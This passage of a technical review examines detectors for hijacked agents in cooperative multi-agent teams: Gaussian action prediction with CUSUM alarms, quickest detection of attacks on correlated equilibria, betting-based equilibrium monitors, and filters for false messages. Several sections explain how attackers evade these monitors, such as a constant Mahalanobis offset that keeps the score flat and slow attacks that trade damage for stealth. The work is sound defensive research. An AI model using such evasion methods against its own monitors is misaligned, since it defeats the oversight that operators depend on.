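The off-diagonal entries of Σ matter a great deal. Suppose a walker usually pushes one joint forward when it pulls another back, and the two commands each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.9. The command (1, −1) is then ordinary, while (1, 1) is very unusual. With the full matrix, their squared distances from the mean are about 1 and 20. A network that models the commands as independent gives both a squared distance of 2, which is the average for a healthy walker.

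Kazari and colleagues tested such a simplified network against an attacker who makes the victim act at random. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker, and it fell close to the 0.5 expected from guessing in Tag (from 0.84 to 0.53) and World Comm (from 0.67 to 0.55).

### A score with a fixed mean

The normality score is the same ratio as before, with probability densities in place of probabilities:

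z = log( density at the action taken / highest density ).

A Gaussian is highest at its mean, and the constants in front of the exponential cancel, which leaves

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) = −½ D².

D is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance between the action and the mean measured in units of the predicted spread.

If the teammate's action really does follow the predicted Gaussian, the mean and variance of z follow in four steps:

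1. The vector y = L⁻¹(a − μ) has mean zero and covariance L⁻¹ΣL⁻ᵀ, which is the identity matrix. Its d components are therefore independent standard normal variables.
2. D² = yᵀy, the sum of the squares of these components.
3. The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so D² has mean d and variance 2d.
4. Since z = −½D², it has mean −d/2 and variance 2d/4 = d/2.

The result does not depend on μ or Σ. A healthy agent whose actions have four components has an expected score of −2 at every step, however closely the observer can predict them. Under the 2023 score, the expected value changed with the predictions.

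Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, used the same squared distance to detect falsified sensor readings in physical control systems. Their formulas also cover a shifted mean. If an attacker shifts the average action by a Mahalanobis distance δ and leaves the scatter around it unchanged, D² has mean d + δ² and variance 2d + 4δ².

### The running sum

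CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. It adds up deviations from an expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In its classical form, each deviation is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the observation under attack divided by its probability without one. As Dán points out, the defender doesn't know the first of these, because it depends on the attack. Kazari and colleagues use the distance of the score from its known mean, in standard deviations:

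u = (z + d/2) / √(d/2).

The observer keeps two sums for each teammate, and both start at zero:

- upward sum = max(0, previous upward sum + u − k)
- downward sum = max(0, previous downward sum − u − k)

The constant k is the slack, a small amount subtracted at every step. Either sum raises the alarm when it passes its own threshold.

The downward sum grows when scores are lower than expected, which means that the teammate keeps taking improbable actions. The upward sum grows when scores are higher than expected, which means that the actions stay closer to the predicted mean than a healthy agent's would. The 2023 detector could not detect this second case. An agent with d = 4 that always takes exactly the predicted action scores 0 at every step, so u = 1.41. With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the upward sum raises an alarm on the sixth step.

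Now suppose that an attacker shifts the same agent's actions by a Mahalanobis length of 2. The expected score falls from −2 to −(4 + 4)/2 = −4, so u averages −1.41, and the downward sum gains 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91 per step. It should pass 5 after about six steps. In this invented run, the attack starts at step 4:

| Step | Score z | u | Downward sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.4 | −0.99 | 0.49 |
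| 3 | −1.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | −5.2 | −2.26 | 1.76 |
| 5 | −2.3 | −0.21 | 1.47 |
| 6 | −4.6 | −1.84 | 2.81 |
| 7 | −3.0 | −0.71 | 3.02 |
| 8 | −4.1 | −1.48 | 4.01 |
| 9 | −4.8 | −1.98 | 5.49, alarm |

The score at step 5 is close to normal even though the attack is under way, and a detector that checked each step separately could easily miss it. The sum also can't fall below zero, so good behaviour in the first three steps doesn't offset abnormal behaviour later, the way it did in the 2023 detector's averages.

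A threshold of 5 is probably too low for real use. If the predictions are exactly right and the steps are independent, a healthy agent with d = 4 triggers the downward alarm roughly once in 250 steps. Five walkers that all monitor one another form 20 monitor-target pairs, so the team would have a false alarm about every dozen steps. Raising the threshold to 10 makes false alarms nearly thirty times rarer but only doubles the delay, to about eleven steps.

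Murguia and Ruths show how to choose the threshold from the false alarm rate an operator can tolerate. They divide the possible values of the sum into small intervals and calculate the probability of moving from each interval to every other in one step. They then use these probabilities to calculate the expected number of steps before a false alarm. Kazari and colleagues instead vary the threshold and report the AUC.

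The slack also has to be chosen. Without it, a healthy agent's sum does not tend to return to zero and will eventually pass any threshold. In Multiwalker, the AUC against the most damaging attack was 0.79 with no slack and 0.99 with a slack of 0.5. But too much slack cancels the evidence of an attack, and against random actions in the same environment, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.55 when the slack rose from 0.5 to 1. The best value depends on the size of the shift, which the attacker chooses. Kazari and colleagues set the slack to 0.05 for the pistons, 0.75 for the hunters in Tag, and 0.5 in the other two environments.

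### Results in four environments

The four test environments were Multiwalker with five walkers, Tag with three hunters, World Comm, and Pistonball with ten pistons. Each piston's action is a single number, and its observation is an image of its surroundings. Kazari and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each attack and again counted an alarm from even one observer as a detection.

The action attack works as in 2023, and random actions need no training. The gradient attack takes the victim's intended action and shifts it slightly in the direction with the lowest value under the victim's own value network. The two adaptive attackers trained on the reward −(R + Σλ|z + d/2|), where the sum is over the observers. As in 2023, a larger λ makes the attacker more cautious, but the penalty now applies to scores both above and below the expected score.

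The first number in each cell is the AUC of the Gaussian detector, and the second is that of the 2023 detector with binned actions:

| Environment | Action attack | Random actions | Gradient attack | Adaptive, smaller λ | Adaptive, larger λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 / 0.972 | 0.995 / 0.855 | 0.674 / 0.566 | 0.929 / 0.818 | 0.954 / 0.788 |
| Tag | 0.993 / 0.948 | 0.843 / 0.893 | 0.653 / 0.858 | 0.988 / 0.964 | 0.968 / 0.944 |
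| World Comm | 0.995 / 0.821 | 0.677 / 0.713 | 0.884 / 0.913 | 0.992 / 0.754 | 0.912 / 0.707 |
| Pistonball | 0.999 / 0.758 | 0.997 / 0.970 | 0.581 / 0.554 | 0.907 / 0.711 | 0.876 / 0.658 |

The Gaussian detector did better than the binned detector in 16 of the 20 comparisons, including all of those with the action attack and the adaptive attackers. It did worse against random actions and the gradient attack in Tag and World Comm. Kazari and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the gradient result: a small change to an action barely affects the Mahalanobis distance, but it can move the action into a bin to which the observer assigned a low probability. They don't discuss the result for random actions. In Tag, the binned detector has the higher average over the five attacks, 0.92 compared with 0.89.

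The Pistonball result is weak evidence for the argument about exponential growth, because a piston's action is a single number and a defender could use many more bins with little extra computation.

The Gaussian detector differs from the binned one in both its prediction and its alarm. To measure each change separately, Kazari and colleagues ran the Gaussian prediction with the older windowed average in place of CUSUM. Averaged over all 20 cases, the AUC is about 0.81 for the binned detector, 0.85 for the Gaussian prediction with a windowed average, and 0.89 for the Gaussian prediction with CUSUM, so each change accounts for about half of the gain. CUSUM helped most against random actions, where it raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.995 in Multiwalker and from 0.83 to 0.997 in Pistonball. In a few cases the windowed average did slightly better.

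Kazari and colleagues also tried the Beta and Dirichlet distributions, and got AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54 against random actions. Scores from these distributions don't have a constant mean, so the detector had to use the windowed average instead of CUSUM. In World Comm, the Gaussian also reached only 0.55 with a windowed average, so its advantage there comes mostly from making CUSUM possible, and much less from describing the actions better.

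In another baseline, each agent checked its own observations for anomalies, since a hijacked teammate changes what the others see. Even against the action attack, this baseline's AUC was only 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag.

At a very low false positive rate, the detector caught the damaging attacks in fewer than five steps on average, and in Multiwalker it could raise the alarm immediately. These averages exclude missed attacks, which the 2023 paper included, so the delays in the two papers aren't comparable.

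Kazari and colleagues also trained one network per monitored agent and let all its observers share it. This reduced the number of networks from N(N − 1) to N, so ten pistons need 10 networks instead of 90. The AUC hardly changed. Against random actions, it fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag and rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm. Sharing only works if the agents have observations of the same size and a similar kind.

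They also tested two compromised agents at once, in Multiwalker and Pistonball, and counted an attack as detected only when the observers had flagged both. The AUC was between 0.983 and 0.998. This is encouraging, but in both environments the detector had already detected a single randomly acting agent almost perfectly. The second hijacked walker also added little harm in Multiwalker, where the action attack reduced the reward to −107.6 with one victim and −109.6 with two.

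### Do only harmless attacks escape?

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. Their own reward figures allow a check. The percentages below give the reward lost under each attack as a share of the loss under the action attack, which did the most damage in every environment:

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
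| None | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Action attack | −107.6 (100%) | 64.9 (100%) | 26.7 (100%) | 83.1 (100%) |
| Random actions | −75.6 (66%) | 68.1 (91%) | 30.4 (66%) | 202.1 (18%) |
| Gradient attack | −42.7 (32%) | 90.4 (31%) | 34.7 (27%) | 215.1 (9%) |
| Adaptive, smaller λ | −96.9 (89%) | 65.1 (99%) | 27.8 (90%) | 95.5 (91%) |
| Adaptive, larger λ | −89.6 (81%) | 69.2 (88%) | 30.1 (69%) | 139.3 (61%) |

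The claim holds for the gradient attack in Pistonball, which did 9% as much damage as the worst attack and had an AUC of 0.581, but it fails for random actions in World Comm. Kazari and colleagues call the loss there negligible, but it is 7.2 points out of 37.6, or 66% of the worst attack's damage. The AUC was 0.677, meaning an attacked episode looked more suspicious than a clean one only about two times in three. The gradient attack in the same environment did less than half as much damage and was much easier to detect. In Tag, random actions did 91% as much damage as the worst attack, with a decent AUC of 0.843, though this is far below the 0.993 for the action attack.

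The paper's evidence supports a narrower claim, that the detector reliably catches attackers trained to do as much harm as possible. That is very useful, but an agent acting at random is about the simplest failure a team could have, and a broken controller might cause it.

Random actions also expose a weakness in the stress test. In Tag, they did more damage than the more cautious adaptive attacker and were harder to detect (AUC 0.843 against 0.968). In World Comm, they did almost as much damage and were far harder to detect (0.677 against 0.912). The adaptive attacker would have done better by acting at random, which it could have learned to do. Its training evidently didn't find the best combination of harm and stealth, so its AUC shouldn't be read as the worst case.

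Kazari and colleagues suggest that random actions can escape detection because they closely resemble the victim's usual policy. Another possibility is that the observers can't predict the victim well. If Σ is about as wide as the spread of random actions, and μ lies near their average, random actions have an expected D² of about d, the same as healthy ones. The team could still suffer badly, because the victim's usual actions depended on things the observers couldn't see. The 2023 foraging result raised the same suspicion, and the experiments don't settle it in either case.

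### A score that ignores direction

The score depends on an action's distance from the predicted mean but not on its direction, so a well-informed attacker can evade the alarm. A healthy agent with d = 4 scatters around the mean with an average D² of 4. If an attacker replaces this scatter with a constant offset of length 2, D² is exactly 4 and the score is exactly −2 at every step, so neither sum ever leaves zero. In the worked example, an offset of the same length triggered an alarm within about six steps only because the attacker left the natural scatter in place.

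Murguia and Ruths analyse attackers of this kind in control systems. Their attacker knows the whole system and the detector, cancels the noise in the sensor readings, and substitutes an offset that never triggers an alarm. In a stable system, the resulting error in the state estimate stays within a limit they calculate. In an unstable one, small deviations can build up, and the error may grow without limit under a detector that checks one reading at a time.

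Against a learned team, the attacker would need to know each observer's μ and Σ, which depend on that observer's private history, and find an offset that works against all the observers at once. The adaptive attackers had an incentive to find such an offset, since their penalty is zero when D² = d, but they still mostly triggered alarms. An attacker with copies of the observers' networks and access to their observations might do better, but Kazari and colleagues didn't test an attacker that used this information to construct a fixed offset.

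### Several peaks and dependent steps

A Gaussian has one peak, but the distribution of a teammate's actions may have several. Suppose a drone is equally likely to pass a tree on the left, with a command of −1, or on the right, with a command of 1, and the observer can't predict which. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it makes flying into the tree the most probable command. A healthy drone scores −0.5 on either side, while a hijacked drone that flies at the tree scores 0, the highest possible score. The upward sum can detect the hijacked drone if it repeats that command for long enough, but a single command of 0 may be enough for the attack to succeed.

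Kazari and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a central monitor may be necessary in such environments. To check the Gaussian assumption, they compared the average score of healthy agents with −d/2 and found a close match:

| Environment | Expected score | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −2 | −2.010 |
| Tag | −2.5 | −2.490 |
| World Comm | −4.5 | −4.441 |
| Pistonball | −0.5 | −0.508 |

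This is weaker support than it looks, because a well-trained network will produce an average score near −d/2 even if the actions aren't Gaussian. If L is multiplied by a factor s, the training objective becomes 2d log s + D²/s² plus a constant. The best choice is s = 1 only if the average of D² equals d, whatever shape the real distribution has. The two-sided drone's score has exactly the right mean, −0.5, but its variance is 0 instead of 0.5. Comparing the variance or the frequency of very low scores would be more informative, because false alarms depend on those.

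The same argument does imply that the method is somewhat robust. If the network fits well in every situation, the mean stays constant even without the Gaussian assumption.

The usual calculations for CUSUM also assume that successive scores are independent. They would be if each prediction were exactly right given everything that determined the earlier scores, but a real observer's errors probably persist. If a hunter swerves around an obstacle that its teammate can't see, the obstacle will still be there at the next step, so one harmless cause will produce several low scores in a row. This positive correlation makes the sums vary more. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with every further step, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as under independence.

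*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses likelihood ratios to handle play that depends on a changing state, but its test requires the policy that the agents are supposed to follow. An observer in a learned team has only an approximation of that policy, based on a partial view. The AUCs of Kazari and colleagues don't rely on independence, because they measured false positives on clean episodes. An operator who wants a trustworthy false alarm rate should likewise set the threshold using recordings of the healthy team instead of calculating it from the formula.

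## Testing whether play still fits an equilibrium

A detector trained on recordings of a healthy team can only compare the team's current play with its past play. Game theory offers another benchmark, the equilibrium, a way of playing in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Detectors that use this benchmark have so far mostly handled simple repeated games, but they come with theorems about detection delay and false alarms that the learned detectors lack.

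### Nash and correlated equilibrium at a crossing

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. Each cell gives driver 1's payoff, then driver 2's:

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Driver 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and none of them can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. This game has three Nash equilibria: driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always waits, the reverse, or each driver goes with probability 1/11. In the third, going earns 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0 on average, the same as waiting, so neither driver can improve. This equilibrium treats both drivers equally, but they earn nothing on average and sometimes crash.

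A traffic light does better. It shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver who sees red knows the other is going, and a driver who sees green knows the other is waiting, so each does best by obeying. They earn 0.5 each on average.

The light is an example of a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution π over joint actions, from which a mediator draws one joint action per round and tells each player only its own part. No player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. In symbols, for every player i and every rule σ that swaps recommended actions for others,

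Σ π(a) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ π(a) uᵢ(σ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ),

where the sums run over all joint actions a, uᵢ is player i's payoff and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less: no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before seeing its recommendation. The coarse version matters for learning agents, because several standard learning algorithms bring average play close to it.

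### An attacker who controls the light

*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies an attacker who takes over the mediator. The players repeat the same game and obey the mediator's recommendations. From some step ν onwards, the attacker draws the recommendations from its own distribution τ instead of the mediator's distribution π, to lower one victim's payoff. The victim knows π but observes only its own payoffs, and has to decide when to raise the alarm.

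An attacker who shows green to both drivers is obvious, because the working light never does that. Giving driver 1 green in 40% of rounds instead of 50% is harder to detect, because no single round looks odd, but it lowers driver 1's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.4.

Kazari and colleagues treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The attacker chooses τ and the starting step, which may depend on the payoffs so far. The attacker must do expected damage of at least ε per step. The defender chooses a stopping rule, which determines after each payoff whether to raise the alarm. The defender loses a fixed amount C for a false alarm. If the attack comes first, the defender loses the difference between its normal average payoff and its actual payoff at every step until the alarm. Payoffs earned before the attack or the false alarm count in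 the defender's favour.

### How fast any detector can be

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Observations follow a distribution f₀ until an unknown moment and f₁ afterwards. The aim is to notice the change quickly while keeping false alarms at least γ steps apart on average. If both distributions are known, the right tool is the classical CUSUM, which adds log(f₁/f₀) at each step. G. Lorden showed in 1971 that for large γ the shortest achievable delay is about

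log γ / D, where D = Σ f₁(x) log( f₁(x)/f₀(x) ).

D is the KL divergence of the attacked distribution from the normal one, and it equals the sum's average growth per step during an attack. In normal play, the running product of the ratios f₁/f₀ from any starting step has a chance of at most 1/γ of ever reaching γ. A threshold of log γ on the sum is therefore high enough to keep false alarms about γ steps apart. During an attack, the sum reaches this threshold after about log γ / D steps.

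With 10,000 steps between false alarms, log γ is 9.21. A divergence of 0.5 then gives a delay of about 18 steps, and a divergence of 0.05 gives about 184. An operator can make false alarms a hundred times rarer while lengthening both delays by only half. A small divergence has a much larger effect, since dividing the divergence by ten multiplies the delay by ten. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the divergence must be at least 0.37 for the average delay to fit within a 25-step episode of Simple Tag.

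For driver 1 at the crossing, the formula gives these figures:

| Rounds with green | Divergence | Delay in rounds | Total loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.0002 | 46,000 | 460 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 457 | 46 |
| 30% | 0.082 | 112 | 22 |

An attacker can do more total damage by doing less in each round. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so an attacker who halves the damage per round can play about four times as many rounds before being detected and do about twice as much harm. In theory, the best attack would be almost undetectable and continue almost forever. Real games end, so Kazari and colleagues impose the minimum damage ε.

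If the observer's whole sequence of observations has the same distribution with and without the attack, the divergence is zero and no test can beat chance. The constant offset that evades the Gaussian detector is still detectable. It keeps the score constant, while a healthy agent's score fluctuates, so a test of the score's variance would find the attack quickly. But no score can detect random actions that look to teammates just like the agent's usual ones.

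Driver 1 monitors its own payoff, the quantity it wants to maximize. An attack it cannot detect at all leaves the distribution of that payoff unchanged, so the attack doesn't reduce its average payoff. Observers who watch a teammate's actions instead can't be sure that an undetectable attack is harmless on average.

### The stealthiest attack and the rule against it

For a given divergence, the most harmful attack has a simple form:

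τ_θ(u) = π(u) e^(−θu) / Σ π(m) e^(−θm).

Here u is the victim's payoff, the sum runs over all its possible payoffs m, and θ sets the strength of the attack. The attack shifts probability from high payoffs to low ones, but every payoff keeps some of its original probability. The mildest attack allowed, θ_min, reduces the victim's payoff by exactly ε per step.

Kazari and colleagues tested this on a version of Chicken, a game much like the crossing, with three actions per player and an average payoff of 6.08. They set ε to 0.5, which makes θ_min about 0.07. The attack then changes the victim's payoffs as follows:

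| Payoff | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.8% | 33.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Under attack | 3.9% | 40.7% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 23.0% | 26.7% |

The defender doesn't know θ or the attack's starting step, so the generalised CUSUM sums log(τ_θ/π) for every possible starting step and every θ from θ_min upwards, and raises the alarm when the largest sum passes a threshold. In practice this takes one ordinary CUSUM against the mildest attack, plus limits on the victim's total payoff over the last one, two, three and more steps, which catch harsher attacks sooner.

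Kazari and colleagues prove that this rule is "asymptotically optimal", meaning that for every attack of the form τ_θ, the ratio of the rule's delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as the required time between false alarms grows without limit. The theorem doesn't establish how close the ratio is to 1 at any particular false alarm rate, or cover attacks of any other form.

An attacker who has to commit to a plan without knowing the detector does best with τ_θ at θ_min, so the restricted family is a sensible one to prepare for. But Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the defender is using this rule might do more harm with a distribution outside the family, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an adaptive adversary. They tested one such distribution and the rule still worked, but they picked it at random, while a real adversary would search for one that the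 rule handles badly.

### Chicken and Sioux Falls

In the Chicken game, with 50,000 steps between false alarms, the rule took around 500 steps on average to detect the mildest attack. The victim lost just under 250 points in that time. This attack has a divergence of about 0.017, for which the classical formula predicts a delay of about 620 steps. The formula gives only the leading term, and the terms it omits still matter at this size.

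Kazari and colleagues compare the loss of 250 points with the roughly 300,000 that the player would earn in 50,000 steps of normal play. This makes the loss look small, because the attack was active for only about 500 of those steps, during which the victim lost 8% of its normal earnings. They also suggest these settings for a game of 500 rounds and a player who can tolerate a loss of 250. But an attack that takes 0.5 points per round would take only 250 over that game even without a detector. In such a short game, the detector does little against the mildest attack and is useful for stopping harsher ones.

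Their larger test is a routing game on the Sioux Falls road network, a standard benchmark with 24 nodes and 76 edges. Each of the 528 players sends goods between two nodes by one of five routes and wants a short total travel time. The game has 5⁵²⁸ joint outcomes, too many to compute a correlated equilibrium directly, so they used a learning algorithm to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. They sorted one victim's payoffs into 1,000 bins, set ε to 0.1 (the average payoff was 4.77), and ran 1,000 episodes of 10,000 steps for each attack. Three attacks used θ values of 0.18, 0.48 and 0.88, and another used a random distribution.

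They report that the detector found the attacks promptly and limited the damage, but they show the delays only as curves. The parameters allow a rough estimate of the delay for the mildest attack. For small θ, the divergence is about θε/2, which gives 0.18 × 0.1/2 = 0.009. With 10,000 steps between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of about 1,000 steps and a total loss of about 100, or 2% of the victim's income while the attack lasts. Whether that delay is prompt depends on how often the drivers make the trip, since at one trip a day it would be almost three years.

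The detector can handle 528 players because it needs only the distribution of the victim's own payoff, which is a single number however many drivers share the roads. It doesn't check whether π is an equilibrium and would work with any fixed distribution. The equilibrium matters because it gives the other players a reason to keep following their recommendations, which keeps the distribution fixed. This reason is weaker with a coarse equilibrium, since a driver might gain by disobeying once it has seen its recommendation. The simulation assumes that everyone obeys.

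### Betting against equilibrium

*Betting on Equilibrium* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), later published as *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, tests whether play fits some equilibrium, without knowing which one. Its monitor doesn't require the players' strategies, but it does require the payoff each player would have earned with a different action.

For each player and each alternative action, the monitor computes a difference X every round, the payoff the player received minus the payoff the alternative would have brought. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so X lies between −1 and 1. In equilibrium no alternative is better on average, so the expected value of X is at least 0. The monitor bets that this is false. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it each round by

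1 − λX,

where the stake λ is the share of its wealth that it risks. If play is in equilibrium, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, and the monitor cannot expect to make money. A non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested is an e-value, and the monitor's wealth is a running product of e-values.

The alarm's threshold comes from Ville's inequality of 1939. If a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and the odds are never in their favour, the probability that their wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 100. The bound holds for a run of any length, so an operator can check after every round and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because repeating it after every round at a fixed level will eventually reject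 a true hypothesis.

Suppose that an alternative action would have earned a player 1 more in 60% of rounds and 1 less in the other 40%. With a stake of 0.2, the monitor's wealth rises by 20% in a good round and falls by 20% in a bad one. The logarithm of its wealth grows on average by

0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 = 0.0201

per round. Reaching 100 requires growth of log 100 = 4.61, which takes about 229 rounds.

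The stake has to suit the odds:

| Stake | Average log growth per round | Rounds to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0088 | 526 |
| 0.2 | 0.0201 | 229 |
| 0.5 | −0.0340 | Wealth shrinks |

A stake of 0.5 loses money in the long run even though the odds are favourable, because a loss halves the player's wealth and a win less than doubles it. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best stake equals the player's average gain from switching, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 here.

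The growth rate of 0.0201 equals the KL divergence between a 60/40 split and an even one, which is the figure for driver 1 when the light shows green in 40% of rounds. The two match because the factors 1.2 and 0.8 are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, the likelihood ratios that the classical CUSUM would use. With a well-chosen bet, evidence accumulates at the rate set by the KL divergence, and no detector can do better on average.

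The size of the gain is rarely known in advance, so Gauthier and colleagues spread the monitor's initial wealth over all stakes between 0 and 1. The wealth on the stakes that suit the situation grows and eventually makes up most of the total. For a gain of 0.2, their theorem guarantees that the monitor reaches a target of 100 in at most 2,400 rounds on average. This is a loose upper bound, about ten times the figure for the ideal stake.

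One weakness of the method as an attack detector is that it assumes any deviation is present when monitoring begins. If play is clean for the first 1,000 rounds and wins and losses of 1 are equally likely, a monitor with a stake of 0.2 will typically have about a billionth of its starting wealth left. An attack that then shifts the odds to 60/40 takes about 1,240 rounds to detect, compared with 229 if it had been present from the start. Spreading the stakes reduces this delay, because small stakes lose little during clean play. CUSUM avoids the problem because its sum can't fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

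### Many players and many bets

Each combination of player and alternative action needs a separate bet. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below α, the monitor has to raise the threshold from 1/α to m/α, where m is the number of bets. Ten agents with five actions each require 50 bets, so with α at 5% the threshold is 1,000.

Gauthier and colleagues also offer a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The monitor finds the largest number k such that at least k bets have at some point reached m/(kα), and flags those bets. In the example, the monitor flags five bets once each has reached 200, even if none has reached 1,000. At a growth rate of 0.0201, a bet reaches 200 in about 263 rounds and 1,000 in about 343.

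The looser rule helps when several deviations appear together. A single suspicious bet must still reach the full threshold, so the rule may not help a team with one compromised agent.

Both rules were tested on a two-player game with two actions per player, in which each player could gain about 0.033 per round by switching to one of its actions. With four bets and α at 0.2, the threshold was 20. Over 300 runs, the strict rule took an average of 1,765 rounds to detect a deviation, and the looser one took 1,545. When the players followed the equilibrium, 3 of 300 runs raised a false alarm within 4,000 rounds, far below the permitted 20%. Larger stakes raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 15.3%, at a stake of 0.4, but never above the limit. Larger stakes also sped up detection, because the losses in this game were milder than in the worst case.

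A monitor that controls its false discovery rate can still flag the wrong agent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose an attacker takes over player 1 and shows heads 80% of the time. Player 2, still playing the equilibrium strategy, wins half the rounds but could win 80% of them by always showing tails. Player 1 wins half the rounds whatever it shows, because player 2 shows heads and tails with equal probability. The monitor therefore flags player 2, whose behaviour hasn't changed, and has no evidence against player 1. Statistically, this isn't a false discovery, because player 2 could do better by changing its strategy.

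### Games with a changing state

In most multi-agent tasks an action affects what happens later, so the monitor would need to work out how the rest of the game would have gone after each alternative action. Gauthier and colleagues consider this intractable and instead use a simpler test of whether an agent is following a specified policy. At each step, the monitor multiplies the wealth by the probability of the agent's action under a suspected alternative policy, divided by the probability of that action under the specified policy. If the monitor doesn't have a specific alternative, it averages over several candidate policies.

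The expected delay is at most (log b + C)/D, where b is the alarm threshold, C is the largest possible one-step change in log wealth, and D is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the agent visits. This assumes the agent has already settled into its long-run pattern of visiting states.

One experiment used a small grid version of football, where the specified policy was a computed Nash equilibrium. The suspect attacker mixed it with a timid policy that moved 90% of the probability of advancing to retreating or standing still. The detection delay grew as 1/ε², where ε is now the share of timid play, so halving that share made detection take about four times as long. In a predator–prey game on a ten-by-ten grid, the specified policy was a random walk, and the suspect sometimes chased the prey instead. The delay scaled the same way with a monitor that averaged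 over five candidate shares. In one sample episode with a share of 0.6, the monitor's wealth passed the threshold of 20 on the eighth step.

These experiments confirm the theory, but their conditions are far from those of a deployed team. The monitor saw the full state, and nobody designed the deviations to cause harm or escape detection. The football policy also needed 5% random play, because otherwise some actions would have had zero probability and a single one would have proved a deviation. Many learned policies always choose the highest-rated action. A monitor with the agent's own observations and a copy of such a policy could detect a hijacked action by comparing it with the policy's choice, but teammates usually have neither the observations nor the copy.

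### Attack or imperfect learning?

Learned teams rarely reach an exact equilibrium, and a test that gathers evidence indefinitely will eventually detect the difference. Suppose honest training leaves an agent with a possible gain of 0.02 per round, from odds of 51 to 49. A monitor with the ideal stake reaches a wealth of 100 after about 23,000 rounds. The alarm is correct because play isn't in equilibrium, but there has been no attack.

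Gauthier and colleagues allow for this with an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could gain at most a small amount by switching. The monitor adds that amount to X before each bet. The natural way to choose this tolerance is to measure how much the agents could gain by switching in clean play. The benchmark then depends on recordings of the healthy team again, and an attack that stays within the tolerance will not trigger the alarm.

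The timing of a departure from equilibrium is better evidence of an attack than the departure itself. A gain from deviating that has been available and unchanged since the start probably comes from training, while one that appears suddenly in a team with fixed policies suggests an attack or a change in the environment. If the agents are still learning, their strategies drift, and the monitor can't easily tell this drift from an attack. The guarantee for repeated games also assumes that players draw their actions from the same distribution every round, which learning agents don't do.

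An attack can also leave play in equilibrium. If the attacker sets the traffic light to show driver 1 green in only 10% of rounds, both drivers still do best to obey, so the betting monitor cannot detect the attack, even though driver 1 loses four fifths of its payoff. A CUSUM on driver 1's payoffs would detect the change in about 25 rounds, because it compares them with the payoffs from the earlier equilibrium.

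## Checking messages before acting on them

Many cooperative teams also exchange messages, which lets an attacker do harm without making the compromised agent act suspiciously. Suppose an attacker controls only the left-hand hunter's messages. That hunter keeps chasing the prey properly, but its false report sends a teammate the wrong way. A detector that monitors actions would flag the misled teammate, but checking the message could prevent the mistake and identify the compromised hunter.

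In most of these teams, the agents learn their language during training. Each agent has a network that turns its observations into a vector (a list of numbers), and its teammates' policies take that vector as an extra input. Training adjusts the sender and the receivers together to raise the team's reward, so the vectors come to mean whatever helps the team. An engineer who reads (0.31, −0.82, 0.05) can't tell what it means, let alone whether it is true. Language models, by contrast, exchange readable text, and *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) trains a detector to score the credibility of that text. Checking whether each vector looks normal isn't enough, because an attacker can also mislead teammates by sending an ordinary vector at the wrong moment.

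### Flagging a false message and repairing it

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) built a filter that learns from examples of attacks. Their attacker controls one agent and alters its outgoing messages but not its actions. The attacker learns to lower the team's reward, with a penalty for making large changes to a message.

The filter consists of two networks. An anomaly detector estimates the probability that each message is false, and the filter treats the message as false with that probability. A reconstructor then replaces each suspect message with an estimate of what the sender would have sent. Both networks train on labelled data, in which the defender knows which messages the attacker changed and what they originally contained. The reconstructor also trains to return genuine messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

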